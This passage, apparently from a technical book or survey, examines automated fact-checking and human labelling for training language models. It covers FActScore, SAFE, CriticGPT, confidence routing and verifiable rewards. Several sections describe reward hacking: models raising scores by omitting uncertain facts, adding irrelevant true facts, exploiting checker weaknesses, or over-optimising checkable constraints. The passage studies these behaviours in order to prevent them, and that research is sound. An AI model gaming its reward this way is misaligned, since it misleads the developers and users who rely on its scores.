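| Calling an ambulance in Japan normally incurs a fee | Users pay nothing | False |
| The number for an ambulance in Japan is 119 | The number is 119 | True |
| Calling 119 in Japan also reaches the fire service | Both services share the number | True |
| A Japanese hospital may charge for treating someone who arrives by ambulance | Treatment can cost money | True |

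Three of the four claims are true, so the reply scores 75%, even though it answers the user's question wrongly. The score also depends on how the program splits the text. If the program had counted the two statements about 119 as one claim, the reply would have scored 67%.

### FActScore

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, gave this procedure a widely used form. They score an answer as follows:

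score = facts that the chosen source supports / all facts in the answer

A model's FActScore is its average score over the questions it answers. The formula assumes that nobody could reasonably dispute whether the source supports a fact, that all facts matter equally, and that the source doesn't contradict itself. Min and colleagues tested it on biographies, with Wikipedia as the source, because these fit the assumptions fairly well. The ambulance reply shows what can happen when some facts matter more than others.

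People did the checking first. Freelancers hired through Upwork for $15 to $25 an hour corrected a list of facts that a language model had extracted from each model-written biography. Other freelancers then compared each fact with Wikipedia and labelled it supported, unsupported or irrelevant. Irrelevant facts lowered the score just as unsupported ones did. This work cost $4 per biography, or about 12 cents per fact. When two freelancers checked the same biographies, they agreed 88 to 96% of the time, depending on which model had written them.

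By this measure InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and the search-based assistant Perplexity 71.5%. But some of the facts labelled unsupported were true. The researchers examined 30 of Perplexity's unsupported facts and found that three were labelling errors. These errors typically occurred because a fact was missing from the person's own Wikipedia page, though another page might contain it.

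Min and colleagues then automated the checking. For each of the three models, the best of their programs came within two percentage points of the human score. But the most accurate program for InstructGPT and ChatGPT scored Perplexity 9.9 points too low, so a developer can't assume that a checker validated on one model will work on another.

A program whose average score is off by only two points can also get many individual verdicts wrong. If it accepts 10 false claims and rejects 10 true ones in a batch of 100, the mistakes cancel out and the average score is exactly right, even though a fifth of the verdicts are wrong. This may not matter for ranking models, but it does for training, which rewards individual answers. Answers with overlooked falsehoods gain an advantage over those whose true claims the program rejects. When Min and colleagues used ChatGPT as the checker, most of its errors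 were overlooked falsehoods, which training can reinforce.

### SAFE and the 100 disputed facts

In 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind introduced the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator (SAFE), which checks claims against Google results instead of a fixed set of Wikipedia pages. It rewrites each claim so that it makes sense on its own, discards irrelevant claims, and by default runs five searches on each remaining claim before giving a verdict.

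The researchers compared SAFE with human raters' verdicts on 16,011 facts from the FActScore biographies. The Decoder reported that SAFE and the raters agreed on 72% of the facts. In a sample of 100 disagreements, SAFE was right 76 times and the raters 19 times. SAFE cost $0.19 per answer, compared with $4 for human raters.

If those 100 cases were typical, SAFE was right and the raters wrong on about 21% of all the facts, while the reverse was true on about 5%. That would be a large advantage, but it depends on who judged the 100 disputes. Neither The Decoder nor VentureBeat's *Google DeepMind unveils superhuman AI system that excels in fact checking* identifies the judges. If they were SAFE's developers, they had an interest in the result and may have known which verdict was SAFE's.

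The raters were also instructed to judge by Wikipedia, so they had to mark a true fact as unsupported if Wikipedia didn't contain it. SAFE could find the same fact elsewhere on the web and accept it. Some of the raters' apparent mistakes may therefore have been correct under their instructions. Checking only disagreements also misses any falsehood that both SAFE and the raters accepted, since it would be among the 72% on which they agreed.

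The researchers described SAFE's performance as "superhuman". AI researcher Gary Marcus, a critic of exaggerated claims about the technology, replied that this might just mean "better than an underpaid crowd worker". He was right that the comparison could not show SAFE to be better than professional fact-checkers, because it did not include any.

A later test gave people and programs more equal access to evidence. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, had three people judge 786 facts from biographies with full access to the internet. They treated the majority verdict as correct and compared three programs with it, including their own, BAFE:

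| Program | Agreement with people | Cost per answer | Time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 70.0% | $0.02 | 0.7 minutes |
| SAFE | 84.5% | $0.49 | 28.7 minutes |
| BAFE | 89.3% | $0.07 | 7.2 minutes |

BAFE first checks each claim against a Wikipedia page. It searches Google only if the page doesn't support the claim, and only once. Zhao and colleagues found that SAFE's repeated searches often returned duplicates, and that search extracts could mislead because they lacked context. Their result suggests that a fact-checker may gain more from reading a good source in full than from collecting more extracts. BAFE's designers ran this comparison themselves, so an independent one would be stronger evidence that BAFE is better.

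### Wrong and ambiguous labels

When an automated checker disagrees with a human label, the label may be wrong. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) looked for such errors in 1,749 items from 14 public test sets. Each item pairs a document with a statement, and the checker must decide whether the document supports the statement.

Reading every item closely would have taken too long, so the researchers first ran four language models on them. They selected cases where at least one model disagreed with the human label, then had three other AI judges assess that model's reasoning. People examined a case only if all three approved. This left 344 items, which took about four minutes each to annotate. At that rate, one person would need about 23 hours for the selected items and 117 hours for the full set.

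Two of the researchers examined each item independently. They initially agreed on only 52.4% of the items, and they reviewed many of the disagreements again to rule out their own mistakes. They concluded that 117 of the original labels were wrong, 159 items were ambiguous, and the model had made the error in the other 68 cases. Mislabeled and ambiguous items together made up about 16% of the full set.

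The verdict on one ambiguous item depended on whether the reader knew that the "Red Devils" are Manchester United. A checker with this knowledge might mark the statement as supported by the document, while a rater who relied only on the document might mark it as unsupported. Either verdict is defensible unless the instructions specify how much outside knowledge to use.

Correcting the labels and removing ambiguous items changed the ranking of the programs. MiniCheck, a small model trained for fact-checking, fell from second place to fifth out of nine. A developer choosing a reward program from the original results might have picked it over three larger models that did better on the corrected set.

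The true number of bad labels is probably higher, because nobody checked the labels that all four models agreed with. The method could also favour programs that reason like the models used to select the items, although Seo and colleagues left those four models out of the ranking.

Other comparisons with human judgement are much smaller. *VeriScore* is a fact-checker that separates claims it can verify from those it can't. UMass Amherst's *PhD Thesis Defense*, an announcement of a talk by VeriScore's developer Yixiao Song, reports that human annotators preferred it to FActScore and SAFE in 93% of cases. That preference doesn't establish that its verdicts are correct. *Improving Factuality with Explicit Working Memory* (2024) compares VeriScore with 120 human judgements, of which 25 were "unable to decide". The remaining 95 are enough to reveal a badly broken checker but too few to measure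 its error rate precisely.

### Claims that matter more

Niwa and colleagues created their Japanese test set partly to address the assumption that all claims matter equally. They collected answers from 11 language models to 85 questions based on misleading information that had circulated on social media, and had three professional annotators judge each of the 1,913 resulting claims. The annotators also recorded whether each claim directly answered the question, and only about a quarter did.

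All six models tested as fact-checkers were less accurate on these direct answers than on supplementary claims. Errors in direct answers matter most to the user, so a score that weights every claim equally can hide a checker's most serious weakness. In the ambulance example, a checker that wrongly accepted the fee but judged the other three claims correctly would be 75% accurate, even though it would give a perfect score to a reply with the wrong answer.

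The annotators worked from web pages that the researchers had retrieved in advance from organisations they considered accountable, such as government bodies and newspapers. If only one of the three annotators found evidence that settled a claim, the label followed that evidence rather than the majority. This exception is sensible because overlooking a source doesn't show that it is wrong. When the annotators' sources conflicted, they settled the label by vote.

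This work cost about $7.50 per claim, roughly 60 times the cost of checking a fact in the FActScore biographies. The FActScore project usually paid one person to compare a fact with Wikipedia, while Niwa and colleagues paid three people to examine up to ten pages. Even so, the annotators could neither confirm nor refute 29% of the claims. A reward that counts every unsupported claim as false would penalise any of these that were true.

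### From score to reward

In 2023, Tian and colleagues used an early method of training on factuality scores. They had a model write several answers, then used direct preference optimisation to train it to prefer the one with the highest score. People did not have to compare the answers, though they had provided the labels used to test the scoring method.

*FLAME* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2024) found that the origin of the preferred answers affects how accurate the trained model is. The 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, an open model from Meta, had a FActScore of 39.1 when it wrote biographies from memory and 55.4 when it could consult retrieved documents. Training the model on the more accurate biographies, written with documents, made it less accurate when it wrote without them.

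| Training on biographies | FActScore | False facts per biography |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating its own biographies | 37.9 | 21.8 |
| Then preferring its own higher-scoring biographies | 41.6 | 20.7 |
| Imitating biographies written with documents | 35.7 | 23.7 |
| Then preferring biographies written with documents to its own | 23.5 | 34.9 |

Lin and colleagues think the retrieved documents introduced facts the model hadn't learned. In their view, training then taught the model to include such facts in its answers, and it made them up when it had no documents. If they are right, paying experts to write more accurate example answers can make the model less accurate when those answers contain facts it hasn't learned. The experiment covered only biographies and a small model, so it doesn't show that expert answers are generally harmful.

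For their full method, FLAME, the researchers used the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 and more varied requests. The model first classified requests by whether they called for facts, as "Give me a brief history of coffee" does but a request for a story about a pig on the moon doesn't. For factual requests, the researchers trained it on its own answers instead of human-written ones. They then trained it on two kinds of preference pairs, one ranking answers by how well they followed instructions and the other by factuality. They discarded factuality pairs in which one answer followed the instructions much better than the other.

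Compared with standard training, FLAME raised FActScore by 5.6 points. An AI judge preferred its answers to the standard model's in 51.2% of comparisons, so the extra accuracy apparently did not make it less helpful. But the reward and FActScore both split answers into claims and look up evidence, so the model may have learned to exploit weaknesses they share. People with full web access could check some of the answers to help rule this out.

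By 2025, researchers were using factuality scores in online reinforcement learning, where the program must score new answers as the model writes them. SAFE is far too slow for this. Scoring the 9.8 million answers in the training run described earlier would also cost about $4.8 million, at the $0.49 per answer that Zhao and colleagues measured. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* made online training practical with the much faster checking mentioned in the previous section.

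### Raising the score by saying less

A model can raise its FActScore by leaving out the facts it is least sure of. Min and colleagues warned of this and recommended reporting, alongside the score, the number of facts and the share of questions a model declines. GPT-4 and ChatGPT had similar scores in their automated comparison, but GPT-4 gave about 61 facts per biography and ChatGPT gave 37.

Zhao and colleagues measured how length affects factual accuracy by asking GPT-4o for biographies of different lengths. About 94.5% of the facts were correct at 100 words, compared with 90.5% at 500 words. To test whether early mistakes were causing later ones, they inserted an error into the first sentence, but the rest of the biography was no less accurate overall. They attribute the decline to the model giving its most reliable information first and then running out of things it knows well.

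Some caution of this kind is useful, since a reader may prefer a short, correct biography to a long one with invented awards. But a reward based only on the share of correct facts sets no limit on that caution, because one safe fact scores higher than a complete answer with a single mistake.

SAFE's developers also introduced F1@K, a score that takes account of how much an answer covers. Here P is the share of stated facts that are correct. R is the number of correct facts divided by K, the number a reader is assumed to want, and can't exceed 1. The score is

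F1@K = 2 × P × R / (P + R)

Suppose a model can state 20 facts and get 19 right, 40 facts and get 35 right, or 80 facts and get 59 right. With these invented figures, the scores are:

| Facts stated | Share correct | F1@40 | F1@80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 95% | 63% | 38% |
| 40 | 88% | 88% | 58% |
| 80 | 74% | 85% | 74% |

The shortest answer scores highest on the share of correct facts, the middle one on F1@40 and the longest on F1@80. The choice of K therefore largely determines how long the model learns to make its answers. Someone has to decide how much detail users want, and the best K for a question about ambulances will be much lower than for a biography.

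Rewarding detail also lets a model raise its score with true facts that the user didn't want. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* describes one case in which a model gave a long, detailed and mostly accurate answer that had little to do with the question. The paper's reward therefore includes relevance as well as accuracy and detail.

SAFE's relevance check was an earlier precaution against irrelevant facts. Zhao and colleagues removed it from BAFE because it sometimes rejected relevant claims and they saw no completely irrelevant ones in ordinary answers. Removing it is reasonable for measuring existing models, but a training reward without such a check could make irrelevant facts more common.

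*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) rewards answers for covering a checklist of facts that its developers prepare for each question before training. It also penalises excessive length and uses a preference reward model to keep answers readable. These rewards partly conflict, so developers have to choose how much weight to give each one. The preference model may also reintroduce preferences that have little to do with truth, including raters' liking for confident prose.

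### Reading the model instead of searching

Searching the web to check every sampled answer is expensive. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, replaced most of these searches with readings of the model's activations, the numbers a neural network computes internally as it processes text. A small program called a probe can learn to recognise patterns in these numbers that tend to accompany false claims.

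The researchers, from the AI company Goodfire, used the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, an open model from Google. Gemma answered questions on subjects such as biology and law. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger Google model, then extracted the factual claims from the answers and used web search to judge them. The researchers trained the probes on Gemini's verdicts to find claims in Gemma's activations and estimate which were false.

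When a probe flagged a claim during reinforcement learning, Gemma had to keep it, withdraw it or correct it. Two other probes, also trained on Gemini's verdicts, scored the withdrawals and corrections. They read the activations of a frozen copy of Gemma, so the model in training couldn't raise its reward just by changing its own activations. It could still write text that misled the probes, but the researchers found no sign that this had undermined the training.

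Prasad and colleagues estimated what the rewards for the first 300 training steps would cost by each method:

- With Gemini and web search: 32,768 samples per step × 300 steps × $0.035 per search = $344,064.
- With probes: 12.43 hours × 128 processors × $2.40 per processor-hour = about $3,818.

The first figure excludes the cost of running Gemini and assumes one search per sample. The second excludes the cost of producing Gemini's original verdicts and training the probes. The comparison is therefore rough, but these omissions are unlikely to erase a 90-fold difference. Both figures are far below the $12 million estimated earlier for having people check every sample.

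The trained system produced 58% fewer false claims than the original model. Most of this improvement depended on running the probes while Gemma wrote. Adding corrections to an answer as Gemma wrote it made the rest of the answer more accurate, which accounted for 35 of the 58 points. Another 13 points came from the corrections and withdrawals themselves, and the remaining 10 came from Gemma making fewer false claims in the first place.

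Without the inserted corrections, the trained model made an average of 63.4 claims per answer, compared with 63.6 before training, so that 10-point improvement did not come from making fewer claims. With the corrections, the average fell to about 59.

The probes caught just over half of the false claims, and about 15% of their alarms were mistaken. Before training, the model kept the true claim in 29 to 44% of these false alarms, but afterwards it almost never did. This is unsurprising, because training rewarded withdrawing or correcting claims but not standing by true ones. Each answer contained only about one false alarm, and the 58% figure already counts the resulting mistakes. But a user who sees a true statement withdrawn cannot tell that the alarm was false.

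Prasad and colleagues still needed people to check the automated fact-checking, and over the course of the project they examined more than 500 randomly sampled examples by hand. For each one, they repeated the web research, checked that the program had extracted the claim properly, and decided whether its verdict made sense in context. These audits covered both the original fact-checking and the scoring of corrections.

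Manual checks were particularly important because Gemini also graded the final results, using much the same instructions and tools. If it consistently accepted a certain falsehood, the probes would learn to accept it too, and the final test would count it as correct. The manual checks could expose such a mistake, but the researchers did not publish the error rate they found. They did the checks while still changing the system, so the results might not have given a single meaningful rate.

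A separate audit of the finished system would be affordable. Checking 500 random verdicts would take about 33 hours at the four minutes per item that Seo and colleagues needed, and would cost roughly $1,000 at $31 an hour.

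## AI help for raters and division of the work, from 2022

People who audit an automated fact-checker can miss errors for the same reasons as people who rate answers, so researchers have tried using AI to help them. A language model can point out possible mistakes for a rater to check, or it can judge the easy cases and leave the rest to people. Both approaches save effort, but a rater may believe a false criticism, and people may never check a case that the model wrongly treats as easy.

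### Critiques of summaries

OpenAI tested written criticism a few months before it released ChatGPT. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained a language model to write critiques, short comments that each point out a flaw in an answer. Each answer summarized one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting. One summary placed a story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique pointed out that the kingdom was in a video game.

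Raters had to list as many flaws as they could find in each summary. Some worked alone, while others saw up to eight critiques from the model, which they could adopt, edit or ignore. Raters who saw the critiques found about 50% more flaws.

A longer list of criticisms may include false ones, so the researchers had people write summaries with a deliberate, hard-to-spot flaw and record what it was. Raters with help found the planted flaw 45% of the time, compared with 27% for those without (each figure ±5 points). The people who planted the flaws also judged whether each criticism was valid. They accepted 71% of the criticisms from raters with help and 73% from raters without it, so help hardly increased the share of false criticisms.

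Most of the extra criticisms were about things the summary had left out, and the number of factual errors found rose modestly. Even with help, raters missed more than half of the planted flaws. Saunders and colleagues also found signs that their models could detect flaws that they did not explain in their critiques, which leaves raters to find those flaws themselves.

### CriticGPT

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to code from ChatGPT's training data. Their critic, CriticGPT, is a model from the GPT-4 family that quotes lines from a program and comments on what is wrong with them.

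To train CriticGPT, the researchers needed programs with known errors. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and described each bug as if they had found it while reviewing someone else's work. These descriptions are unusually reliable gold labels because the person who wrote each one also created the bug. The contractors then ranked several critiques of the altered program, and CriticGPT learned from the rankings through a reward model and reinforcement learning.

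The drawback is that the errors people insert differ from those language models make. The basic version of CriticGPT learned not to report many types of error that were rare among the inserted bugs.

One test program was supposed to open only files inside a folder called /safedir. The code checked that a file's path began with those characters, so files in /safedir2 would also have passed. CriticGPT caught this security hole, but the same critique flagged the program for opening files only for reading, although the request hadn't asked for anything else.

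CriticGPT found substantially more of the inserted bugs than contractors who reviewed the code alone, and so did ChatGPT when simply asked for a critique. The contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code, and took about 50 minutes per program. McAleese and colleagues think the contractors did worse mainly because they made fewer comments, and also because they didn't know some of the software libraries. Contractors preferred CriticGPT's critique to a human one in 63% of comparisons on bugs that ChatGPT itself had produced and earlier raters had caught.

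CriticGPT's critiques contained more imaginary bugs and trivial complaints than critiques written by people. Longer critiques were more likely to include the real bug, but also a false one. The researchers could adjust how many comments CriticGPT made, but they didn't know which balance would produce the best training data.

OpenAI's researchers also tested teams, in which a contractor started from CriticGPT's comments and could delete, edit or add to them. The teams' critiques were more complete than those of people working alone, but no more complete than CriticGPT's. Contractors deleted comments more often than they added new ones, so the teams made fewer false criticisms than CriticGPT, though still more than people working alone. The contractors therefore helped mainly by removing false criticisms, which does little about errors that the AI overlooks.

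### Whether critiques improve raters' verdicts

In the most direct test of whether finding more bugs helps a rater choose the better program, critiques from an early version of the critic made no significant difference. Contractors saw two solutions to a difficult programming problem, only one of which passed its tests, and had 20 minutes to choose the correct one without running either.

McAleese and colleagues suspect that the critic was at a disadvantage, because they had sampled many ChatGPT solutions to find suitable pairs while the critic had only one attempt at each program. Reinforcement learning also samples many answers and reinforces those that score well, so the errors that remain after training may be the kind that a single critique misses.

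In another experiment, the researchers looked for mistakes in existing labels by running CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that a contractor had rated "flawless", most of which were not code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the contractor decided that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second contractor rated "flawless" answers without critiques, they gave a similarly low rating only 6% of the time.

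The method seems useful for choosing which labels to recheck, although about three reviews find no serious problem for each one that does. The results don't show that critiques make people four times as good at finding errors, because the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had already picked out as suspicious. That rate might have been higher than 6% even if contractors had never read the critiques. There was also no answer key, and some contractors may have believed a false criticism.

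The researchers did not test whether feedback from raters given critiques trains a better model, because the experiment would have been too expensive. They warn that critics may introduce consistent biases, as an AI assistant can when several raters consult it.

### Sending uncertain sentences to people

Unlike critiques, which give every rater more to read, confidence routing reduces the number of items raters see. The machine decides the cases where it is confident, and people decide the rest. Jain and colleagues tested this at Google DeepMind on the 1,918 Gemini sentences described earlier. Their automated fact-checker, a version of Gemini with web search, was right on 87.7% of them, compared with 75.1% for single human ratings and 80.6% for majority verdicts.

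Voting therefore added only 5.5 points. These sentences had an average of 5.5 ratings, and a majority vote of five independent raters, each right 75% of the time on every sentence, would have reached about 90%, as calculated earlier. The shortfall suggests that raters tended to err on the same sentences. The study's appendix gives the majority's accuracy as 84.7%, also well below 90%, without explaining the difference.

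The fact-checker was more accurate than people overall, but people did better on the sentences it was unsure about. To measure its confidence, the researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence and discarded runs that broke the required format, which left an average of about 33. They took the most common verdict as its answer and the share of runs that gave this verdict as its confidence. For example, if 30 of 33 runs call a sentence accurate, the confidence is 91%.

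With the cutoff at 62%, people judged 280 sentences, or about 15%. The AI was right on 60.5% of these and the human majority on 71.3%. The numbers of correct verdicts below are approximate, because they come from the published percentages:

| AI's confidence | Sentences | Correct with AI alone | Correct with routing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 62% | 1,638 | 1,513 | 1,513 |
| 62% or below | 280 | 169 | 200 |
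| Total | 1,918 | 1,682 (87.7%) | 1,713 (89.3%) |

At $31 an hour and the first experiment's speed, having people check 280 sentences costs about $1,900 in wages, compared with $13,000 for all 1,918. The $1,900 works out to roughly $60 for each additional correct verdict. The accuracy gain may be smaller on new sentences, because the researchers chose the cutoff using the same sentences on which they measured accuracy.

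Routing cannot correct mistakes that the AI makes confidently. Of the AI's roughly 236 mistakes, about 125 were on sentences that it decided alone, so even perfect raters would have raised total accuracy only to about 93.5%. A falsehood repeated on many websites could easily be among these mistakes, because every run of the fact-checker may find it and give the same wrong verdict.

A developer could estimate the number of confident mistakes by having people check a random sample of these sentences. In this study, a sample of 200 would have contained about 15 of them.

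### Evidence and over-reliance

Total accuracy rose to 91.3% when people judging the uncertain sentences could see the AI's search results and selected quotations. Jain and colleagues had chosen this kind of help after giving separate groups of raters different parts of the fact-checker's output. The table shows how often individual ratings were right on the 280 uncertain sentences.

| What raters saw | All 280 sentences | AI's verdict was right | AI's verdict was wrong |
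|---|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, plus the AI's reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | About 45% |

(The 45% follows from the other figures in its row and the AI's accuracy on these sentences. The last two columns sort sentences by the AI's verdict even for the groups that didn't see it.)

The bottom row shows over-reliance, in which raters follow an AI assistant's wrong verdict when they would have done better alone. Raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts did best when the AI was right and worst when it was wrong. The AI was wrong on about 40% of the sentences that routing had selected, so the losses cancelled most of the gains.

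Raters who see only quotations have to decide for themselves what the quotations mean, and may notice that one concerns the wrong year or covers only part of the sentence being checked. If the AI also gives a verdict, raters can accept that instead. Its reasoning presents the same sources as support for a conclusion, so raters have less reason to look for such problems.

The other groups' results fit this explanation, though the study didn't observe how raters reached their decisions. When the AI was wrong about a sentence, showing its overall verdict with either its reasoning or a confidence score lowered raters' accuracy by a statistically significant amount, but showing the verdict alone did not. Accuracy fell even though the display warned in several places that the information could be misleading, and the confidence score on these sentences was never above about 62%.

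Search results and quotations helped raters when the AI's verdict was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong. The AI may sometimes have misread a good source. A rater could then still reach the right answer by reading the quotation, but probably not by trusting the AI's summary.

Debate is another way to avoid steering raters towards one answer. AI systems argue for opposing answers, and a person decides between them. According to Jain and colleagues, earlier experiments found that debate helped when the debaters had information the judge lacked, such as the text of a story. When the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate helped little, and extra rounds added nothing. In their own later test, raters saw one version of the fact-checker's output arguing that a sentence was accurate and another arguing that it wasn't. Single ratings were right 64.9% of the time, against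 67.3% without help, a difference that could be due to chance. Debate didn't cause over-reliance, but it also didn't help when the AI was right. Raters may have ignored it because it contained twice as much text as the next longest form of help. The researchers also hadn't trained the model to argue both sides, so this was a weak test of what debate could achieve.

### When practice replaces the help

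The rise from 89.3% to 91.3% may not be due entirely to evidence. The 89.3% came from the first experiment, before raters had much practice. For the 91.3%, the researchers reopened the task to everyone who had taken part in the earlier experiments, so many raters may have had more experience.

A later experiment gives a fairer comparison, because practised raters worked with and without help during the same period. Without help, their single ratings on the 280 uncertain sentences were right 74.1% of the time, compared with 67.3% for the unassisted group in the table. Search results and quotations no longer made a significant difference. With routing and majority votes, total accuracy was 90.3% without help and 90.5% with the search results and quotations.

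Practised raters had probably become better at finding similar sources themselves, which would make the AI's search less useful, though the study didn't test this. More capable people may also have been more likely to return, which would explain some of the apparent learning.

Showing these raters the AI's reasoning, verdicts and confidence as well as the evidence lowered the accuracy of their single ratings on the uncertain sentences to 70.0%. An assistant tested on newcomers could therefore make experienced raters less accurate, and the developer might not notice without repeating the test as raters improve.

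Better-motivated raters may also benefit less from help. Among raters with the accuracy bonus described earlier, single ratings were right 72.4% of the time with evidence and 68.9% without it, a difference that was not statistically significant.

### The people behind the gold labels

All these results depend on gold labels from a separate pool of raters specially trained in fact-checking. Three of these raters judged whether each sentence was accurate. The researchers used the majority verdict and discarded any sentence that at least one of the three thought needed no checking. They reviewed some of the labels by hand and found them very accurate, but they give no error rate.

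The improvements are small enough that errors in the gold labels could matter. Routing and evidence together added about 69 correct verdicts, and if 4% of the gold labels were wrong, about 77 sentences would be affected. That rate is plausible, since Seo and colleagues judged about 16% of the items in their 14 public test sets to be mislabelled or ambiguous. Label errors may also be most common among the 280 uncertain sentences, because conflicting evidence could have confused both the AI and the people who made the labels.

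Random mistakes in the gold labels would tend to lower the measured accuracy of both people and the AI. Mistakes that the labels shared with one side could favour that side. If the trained raters and the study's participants believed the same misleading website, the participants' mistakes would count as correct. The AI could benefit similarly, because it had learned from example fact-checks by another group of trained raters. To find out whether either side benefited, someone would have to recheck the disputed sentences without knowing which verdict came from the AI.

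### Human labels for suspicious comparisons

Developers can also concentrate human effort on the preference comparisons that a machine is most likely to get wrong. In the method that Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, developed at Microsoft, a language model such as GPT-4o first chooses the better answer in every pair. (The name stands for reinforcement learning from targeted human feedback.) The researchers train a reward model on these choices and then calculate a margin for each pair:

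margin = score of the chosen answer − score of the rejected answer

A large positive margin means the reward model scores GPT-4o's choice well above the alternative, while a small or negative margin means the choice doesn't fit the pattern of GPT-4o's other choices. For example, if GPT-4o usually picks the more accurate of two summaries but once picks one with an invented detail, the reward model may give that summary the lower score, which makes the margin negative.

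The method keeps the pairs with large positive margins and automatically reverses the choices in pairs with the most negative margins. People label the pairs with low but less extreme margins, where automatic reversal would be riskier. The researchers then train a new reward model on the trusted pairs and the human labels. They usually include each human label four times so that the far more numerous AI labels don't outweigh the human ones. They repeat the process several times on a quarter of the data, then use the final reward model to label all of it.

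The researchers tested this on Anthropic's early comparisons of chatbot answers and OpenAI's comparisons of Reddit summaries. Accuracy here means agreement with reference labels they had prepared from existing human choices. The win rates show how often another AI model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, preferred a trained model's answers to the answers it gave before preference training.

| Measure | Anthropic's chatbot answers | OpenAI's Reddit summaries |
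|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with GPT-4o's labels alone | 74.7% | 78.8% |
| Accuracy after adding targeted human labels | 89.6% | 88.0% |
| Share of human labels used | 6% | 7% |
| Win rate with AI labels only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| Win rate with the targeted method | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| Win rate with all reference labels | 55.7% | 60.2% |

The method appears to need 93 to 94% fewer human labels and produce a slightly better model. On Anthropic's data, each label on a deliberately chosen pair improved accuracy about 16 times as much as a label on a random pair, and on OpenAI's about five times as much.

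Nobody labelled anything for this experiment. When the method required a human label, the researchers used a reference label. They had made these labels by training a reward model on all the original human choices and reversing the ones it disagreed with, 25% of Anthropic's and 20% of OpenAI's. The experiment therefore relied on every human label in these datasets, although the method itself used only a few. The reversals also made the labels more consistent with what a reward model can learn, which probably made the accuracy target easier to reach than it would have been with people's actual choices.

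Xu and colleagues defend the reversals by showing that the changes raised the trained models' win rates from 51.0% to 55.7% on Anthropic's data and from 59.4% to 60.2% on OpenAI's. But Claude judged those comparisons too, and its preference doesn't establish that the reversed labels were more truthful. The original data are also poorly suited to measuring factual grounding, because neither set of raters had to check answers against outside sources.

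The method shares the main weakness of confidence routing. If GPT-4o chooses a plausible falsehood and the reward model has learned to favour similar answers, the margin will be large and a person will probably never check the pair. People check a few large-margin pairs at the start, but these make up less than 0.1% of the data. That is enough to notice that GPT-4o has badly misunderstood the task, but too few to find uncommon factual errors.

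### Human labels as a guide to more data

Skywork AI uses its careful human labels to find and correct weaknesses in its reward model. Liu and colleagues first test the reward model on the human gold labels described earlier. For each test pair, they then retrieve similar pairs from a large pool of public data. The number depends on p, the probability that the reward model gives to the human choice:

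- If p is 0.5 or less, they retrieve eight pairs.
- If p is above 0.5, they retrieve 8 × (1 − p) pairs, rounded up.

A mistake by the reward model therefore leads to eight more examples of the same kind. A correct choice made with 60% confidence leads to four more, and a correct choice made with 95% confidence leads to one. Several language models label the new pairs, using similar human-labelled pairs as examples, so an error in one human label can spread to as many machine labels as a careful label can improve.

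This stage produced about 1 million pairs, some labelled by people and some by language models. A second stage processed tens of millions more without any new human labels, and the final training set contained 26 million. Even if people had labelled every pair in the first stage, the procedure would have needed at least 96% fewer human labels than a fully manual process, not counting those already in the public data.

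Skywork's measure of quality is more informative about factual accuracy than Claude's preferences are. Liu and colleagues tested their reward models on seven public benchmarks, one of which covers answers that are unambiguously right or wrong. On that benchmark, their 8-billion-parameter model based on Qwen3, an open language model, scored 75.1. INF-ORM, a 70-billion-parameter model with the highest average among the earlier open reward models they compared, scored 64.4. Across all seven benchmarks, the Qwen3-based model averaged 79.3 and INF-ORM averaged 73.8. The two reward models started from different language models, so better data may not account for the whole difference.

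In the second stage, Skywork keeps a pair without relabelling it if the reward model is confident that the existing label is right. This saves a great deal of computing, but if the label and the reward model both rank a false response higher, the pair enters the training data uncorrected.

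## Experts who write tests, answer keys and rubrics, from 2024

If a question has a known answer, someone can write it down once and a program can compare every response with it, so a rater or reward model doesn't need to judge each one. A training signal that comes from running a test or comparing a response with a reference answer is called a verifiable reward. Verifiable rewards move human work from judging responses to preparing answer keys and tests. A mistake in a key then affects the score of every response to that question.

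### How one key scores many answers

*Tulu 3* (2024), which describes how the Allen Institute for AI trained a family of open models, introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards". The researchers kept the usual training formula, including the term that holds the model near its starting point, but replaced the reward model with a function that gave 10 points for a correct answer and none for an incorrect one.

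They assembled about 30,000 prompts. Half were mathematics problems, for which a program extracted the final result and compared it with the answer key. The other half were requests with a constraint that a program can check, such as Lambert's example of a poem about a goldfish in which every sentence starts with "g". In one experiment, the model wrote about 100,000 answers to 7,473 school mathematics problems, so each answer key was used about 13 times.

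A program rewards only what it checks, so one that checks only first letters can give full marks to a poem on the wrong subject. The Tülu researchers reported over-optimisation on prompts with constraints, and models that moved further from their starting point usually had lower average scores across all the team's tests.

The Chinese developer DeepSeek used verifiable rewards on a much larger scale, as Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. They trained a model called R1-Zero directly from a pretrained one. A program compared its mathematical results with answer keys and ran its code against prepared tests, and the model earned further reward for formatting its answers as required. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a US mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

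R1-Zero generated 16 answers each time a question came up and 512 answers per training step, or about 5.3 million answers over 10,400 steps. The run went through its questions 1.6 times, so it used each answer key to score about 26 answers on average.

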